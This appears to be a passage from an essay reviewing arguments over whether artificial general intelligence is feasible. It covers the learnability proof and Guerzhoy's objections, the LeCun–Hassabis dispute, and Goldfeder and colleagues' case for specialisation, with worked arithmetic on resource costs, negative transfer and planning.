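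The summary of the theorem in Neerlandistiek (2024), an online magazine about Dutch language and literature, includes the necessary qualification that the theorem holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Every practical learning method makes such assumptions. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same small pattern detectors across a whole picture, so it doesn't have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each part of the picture. This assumption is very good for photographs, though bad for arbitrary data. We don't know whether equally good assumptions exist for all of human behaviour, but children acquire it with whatever assumptions they are born with.

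van Rooij and colleagues present their result as a lower bound. Since Dr Ingenia's conditions are better than any real engineer's, they reason, a real engineer must face a task at least as hard. Guerzhoy replies that they made her task easier in some ways and harder in another, by requiring her method to cope with any source of data. The result therefore isn't a lower bound on the difficulty of learning from people.

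He also considers a way to repair the proof. People can carry out algorithms with pen and paper, including some whose results are practically impossible to predict. For example, someone might encrypt a message with a one-time pad, a secret list of random numbers used once. No learner could predict the encrypted message without the pad, so some human behaviour is unlearnable. But another person couldn't predict it either, so a system doesn't need this ability to be human-like. Such cases also wouldn't make Dr Ingenia's task hard, because she only has to beat chance on average. If 1 per cent of situations involved secret codes, her program could fail on all of those and still easily succeed on the rest.

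Her standard is so low that existing programs seem to meet it for a good deal of human behaviour. Language models continue human writing far better than chance, and Centaur predicts people's choices in many psychology experiments. These results make it hard to believe that imitating people slightly better than chance is infeasible, although the programs cover only part of what people do and don't refute a theorem about how difficulty grows with the size of the problem.

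Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from the origin of human beings. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced people who use language. If no physical process could do this without an astronomical amount of computation, then either P equals NP or humanity is the result of an exponentially unlikely accident. This is a good objection to the broad claim that creating human-level cognition is intractable. It is weaker against the claim about learning from examples, because evolution didn't produce people by learning from examples of human behaviour. Evolution also took billions of years, so the argument leaves open whether anyone could repeat the result with realistic resources.

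Guerzhoy's objections defeat the proof that human behaviour is too hard to learn. As he acknowledges, they don't show that it is easy enough to learn, and nobody else has shown this either.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They argue that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible because people are complex systems, and no model we can make will capture how such systems behave in open-ended environments. This objection would apply even with unlimited computation. But a model can be useful without being exact. Weather forecasters can often predict whether it will rain tomorrow, even though they can't predict the wind direction at noon a year from today. People also act in open-ended environments without an exact model of one another, so general intelligence can't require one.

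### LeCun's chess player and Hassabis's Turing machine

In December 2025, LeCun said on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. His main example was chess, at which humans are terrible compared with machines because humans lack the speed and memory to explore many sequences of moves.

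Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from, but said that a general architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also said that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines (idealised computers that can run any program). He found it remarkable that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747, and that a brain which evolved for hunting and gathering could play chess as well as Magnus Carlsen does.

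In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, develop the chess example. They say Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since a program that plays far better is not particularly hard to write. They think we overlook this because we judge human abilities against those of other humans.

Carlsen does lose to computers, but his losses show a limit on his power rather than his generality. Generality depends on how many domains a person can learn to a given standard. Chess is one of those domains if the standard is a sound game against other people, which millions can play, but not if it is matching the best machine. LeCun attributes people's losses to computers to a shortage of speed and memory. That shortage limits one kind of search, but it gives no reason to think that people can learn only a few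 kinds of thing.

Hassabis's distinction between general and universal intelligence is sound, but his appeal to Turing machines doesn't help much. A programmable pocket calculator is also approximately a Turing machine, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. Being able to run any program is different from being able to find the right one. The calculator could in theory try every possible program until one fitted the data, but this may take far too long.

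A person can be too slow to run even a known program. With a pencil and enough paper, someone could carry out the arithmetic that IBM's figures attribute to Deep Blue, but at one operation a second, one second of the machine's work would take about 360 years. A system that can do something "given enough time" therefore may not be able to do it in a lifetime. What people have learned and built within real lifetimes, including Hassabis's examples of science and aircraft, is much better evidence of what they can do in that time.

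Goldfeder and colleagues make a similar point in their answer to him. They deny confusing the two terms, because they think humans have neither universal intelligence nor the ability to learn any computable task. Even if the brain is approximately a Turing machine, which they doubt, its limited memory, time and attention let it handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They say humans feel general because they can't see their own blind spots.

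However, the sliver looks tiny only if random problems count as much as useful ones, as they did in Goertzel's percentage of solvable problems. People can also discover some of their blind spots. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation, which bats can use but most people can't. Engineers built sonar, which also locates objects by their echoes, during the First World War. Around 1940, biologists using a detector for sounds too high for people to hear showed that bats navigate by echoes. An unaided person still can't hunt moths in the dark, but someone who can investigate a missing sense and build a substitute isn't confined to the tasks evolution prepared them for. *General Intelligence Is Not an Illusion*, a summary of an online reply to LeCun, similarly argues that people extend their range by moving some of their reasoning into proofs, symbols and tools.

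### Energy divided among infinitely many tasks

The 2026 paper's main argument about resources is that, given a fixed supply of energy, a system that concentrates it on a limited set of tasks should outperform one that spreads it over infinitely many. If E units of energy are divided evenly among n tasks, each task gets E/n, which approaches zero as n grows. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that a system able to do literally anything computable is not feasible. They connect this with the no-free-lunch theorem, though that theorem is about the number of look-ups and doesn't involve energy.

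The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if the system learns each task separately. A child who learns to add can add any two numbers, so one method covers infinitely many sums. Working out each sum takes some effort, but the child learns the method only once, and nobody has to do all the sums. The resources needed to learn many tasks therefore depend on how much of the learning those tasks can share.

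Suppose a general learner uses 1,000 units of resources to acquire knowledge that is useful everywhere, such as language, arithmetic and how objects behave, and then 1 more unit on each task. A specialist uses 50 units to learn one task from scratch. For n tasks, the general learner uses 1,000 + n units and the specialists use 50n. The specialists use fewer units in total for up to 20 tasks. At 21 tasks, they use 1,050 and the general learner uses 1,021, and the gap grows with each additional task.

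If the tasks have less in common, the general learner has to spend more on each one:

| General learner's cost per task | Its total for 21 tasks | Its total for 100 tasks | When it is cheaper than specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,021 | 1,100 | From 21 tasks |
| 30 | 1,630 | 4,000 | From 51 tasks |
| 50 | 2,050 | 6,000 | Never |
| 60 | 2,260 | 7,000 | Never |

The specialists use 1,050 units for 21 tasks and 5,000 for 100. If the shared knowledge saves nothing on later tasks, the general learner never recovers its first 1,000 units. So the same limits on energy can favour one general system or many specialists, depending on the tasks. We have to measure which they favour, because we can't infer it from the fact that energy is finite.

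### When learning one task harms another

Learning several tasks together can also make performance worse, an effect called negative transfer. Goldfeder and colleagues say this can happen because the tasks compete for a network's limited capacity or because they push the same parameters in opposite directions during training.

A network with one parameter can show how this works. Suppose two tasks each have a best setting for that parameter, and each task's own data give an estimate of its best setting with an average squared error of 4. If the network uses the average of the two estimates for both tasks, random errors partly cancel and contribute only 2. But the average also misses each task's best setting by half the distance between the two best settings. If they are 1 apart, this adds 0.5², for a total of 2.25, so sharing helps both tasks. If they are 10 apart, it adds 5², for a total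 of 27, and separate estimates would be much more accurate for both tasks.

More data can reverse the result even for similar tasks. If each task has enough data to reduce its own error to 0.2, sharing gives an error of 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35, which is higher than the 0.2 from learning separately. Sharing is therefore most useful when data are scarce, and a specialist with plenty of data may gain nothing from it.

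Interference also changes the earlier resource comparison. Suppose the general learner needs 1 unit to learn each new task, plus 1 more to repair the damage to each task it already knows. The second task takes 2 units, the third 3 and the hundredth 100. The total for n tasks is 1,000 + n(n + 1)/2. The general learner needs fewer units than the specialists only when there are between 29 and 70 tasks. At 100 tasks, it needs 6,050 units and the specialists need 5,000.

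Splitting the tasks between two general learners, with 50 each, would take 2 × (1,000 + 1,275) = 4,550 units, less than putting them all in one learner or giving each its own. Some large language models use a similar design. For each piece of text, a routing mechanism selects a few parts of the network and leaves the rest idle. The model needs enough memory for all the parts, but the computation for any one piece of text stays low.

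Goldfeder and colleagues treat these models as an acknowledgement that uniform generality doesn't work, because the models perform best by specialising internally. This describes the design reasonably well, but it counts against general intelligence only if a general system must handle every task in the same way. DENDRAL combined specialised rules in one program in the 1960s, and the human brain has specialised regions. Neither one's abilities depend on whether its parts are alike.

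### Planning in the worst case

Goldfeder and colleagues observe that much of what people mean by doing anything comes down to planning, and that planning is intractable in the worst case. They cite Tom Bylander's 1994 analysis of planning in STRIPS, a format that describes a situation as a list of facts that are true or false, and each action as a change to some facts that is possible only when certain facts hold. No known method can quickly decide, for every such problem, whether any sequence of actions leads to the goal. Planning with uncertain outcomes is at least as hard.

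The number of possible situations doesn't determine how hard a plan is to find. If someone moves house with 60 boxes, each box can be in the old house or the new one, which allows 2⁶⁰ arrangements, more than a billion billion. The plan is still easy, because the person can carry the boxes over one at a time and finish in an afternoon. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 60 discs, the shortest solution takes 2⁶⁰ − 1 moves, or about 37 billion years at one move a second, so nobody could finish it, however intelligent they were.

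Worst-case results on planning apply to humans as much as to machines. People can't solve every planning problem quickly, but they still organise weddings, build bridges and cross oceans by looking for structure in the problem, settling for plans that are good enough, and changing the plan when something goes wrong. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that planning is possible in practice. They conclude only that there is no reason to expect generality across arbitrary environments to require few resources, and they are right.

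They add that a specialised agent can avoid the worst cases by restricting the situations it handles. A program that plans only parcel deliveries can use the structure that all delivery problems share. But a general agent can use the same structure once it recognises a delivery problem. Recognising the problem takes some time and storing the method takes some memory, and worst-case theory doesn't establish whether these amounts are small or large.

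### Where specialists have the advantage

AlphaFold is the 2026 paper's leading example of what specialisation can achieve. It was designed and trained to predict protein structures, and it was far more accurate than earlier methods. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that a single AI system that also had to fold laundry would match AlphaFold at predicting protein structures, unless it developed specialised parts.

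This is plausible, but AlphaFold's success isn't a direct test of it, because the leading methods it overtook were also specialised in proteins. A direct test would give a general system and a specialist the same computation and data, then compare them on proteins. The general system would probably lose if it had to spend half its computation on laundry. It might win if there were too little protein data to make use of all the computation, and if training on related subjects, such as chemistry, improved its predictions.

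A program can focus on a domain without people having to write down knowledge about it. Goldfeder and colleagues accept Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that methods that make good use of more computation tend to beat those that rely on human knowledge. They expect future protein programs to need less expert knowledge about proteins, but still to benefit from working only on proteins. Such programs would avoid the manual recording of knowledge that made expert systems laborious to build.

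They also argue from biology that species face trade-offs, so natural selection tends to favour those adapted closely to local conditions. A generalist may have traits that suit several environments, but it won't have the best combination for any of them. However, selection doesn't always favour specialists. Koalas, which eat almost nothing but eucalyptus, do well while their food supply lasts, but rats also survive because they eat nearly anything and so do well when conditions vary. Similarly, companies with a single product don't drive out every company with several.

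These arguments support the claim that no finite system can be the best at everything. They also give good reasons to expect that a specialist will often beat a general system with the same budget at the specialist's own task. But they don't rule out general intelligence. A general doctor may be worse at heart surgery than a surgeon and worse at setting bones than an orthopaedist, and still treat a wide range of illnesses competently. To rule out general intelligence, the arguments would have to show that spreading resources across many domains leaves too little for competence in most of them. Neither the argument about dividing energy nor the one about worst-case planning shows this, and people are a counterexample unless "general" means universal.

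### Speed of adaptation as a replacement

Goldfeder and colleagues define words differently from the people they criticise. They want a definition of the field's goal to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and they find that each common definition of AGI fails at least one of these tests. They reject the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues as inconsistent because it requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and no adult is truly general. This is an objection to the name, since the definition describes the same system whatever we call it. Well-educated adults exist, so the combination of abilities must be possible.

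Legg and Hutter proposed a measure of average performance, on which systems can score higher or lower without excelling in every environment. Critics call their definition infeasible because no finite system could have strong ability in all computable environments, but a measure can be useful even if no system reaches the top score.

As a replacement, Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system would qualify if it could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They think the most promising approach is to have systems learn from unlabelled data and build internal models of how the world works.

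The system they propose would be extremely general, whatever its name, and more powerful than an AGI that only matched the median human. If finite resources made AGI impossible, they would be an even greater obstacle to this system. The proposal avoids some of the difficulty by requiring the system to learn each task when needed, without mastering them all at once, so it uses no resources on tasks it never encounters. But this also makes general intelligence easier to achieve if it is defined as an ability to learn, as Chollet defines it, and they say that their own definition is closest to his.

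Much of the dispute is about what "general" means. Hassabis calls the brain general because it can learn many of the things people care about, while LeCun and his co-authors call it specialised because it can't learn most conceivable things. Both sides accept that finite systems must specialise to some extent and that people can learn a wide range of skills. They could still disagree about facts, such as how much different tasks share and whether one large model will be cheaper than a collection of specialists.

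Speed of adaptation is useful to measure because it separates learning from what a system already knows, but it can't replace separate measures of breadth and power. Suppose one system can learn any of 100 tasks in ten hours, and another can learn one task in an hour but can never learn the other 99. If we average only over the tasks each system can learn, the narrow one is ten times faster. A system might also reach a beginner's level in a minute and never improve, while another takes a month and becomes better than any human.

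The measure also needs a limit on resources, because a developer may be able to shorten the learning time by using a thousand computers instead of one, even if the system needs just as much data and far more energy. And someone has to decide which tasks to include. Goldfeder and colleagues limit their definition to tasks with "utility" so that a system doesn't have to learn infinitely many useless ones, but they leave the meaning of utility open. Which of two systems learns faster can depend on the tasks, the level of skill and the resources allowed, so a ranking by speed has to specify all three.
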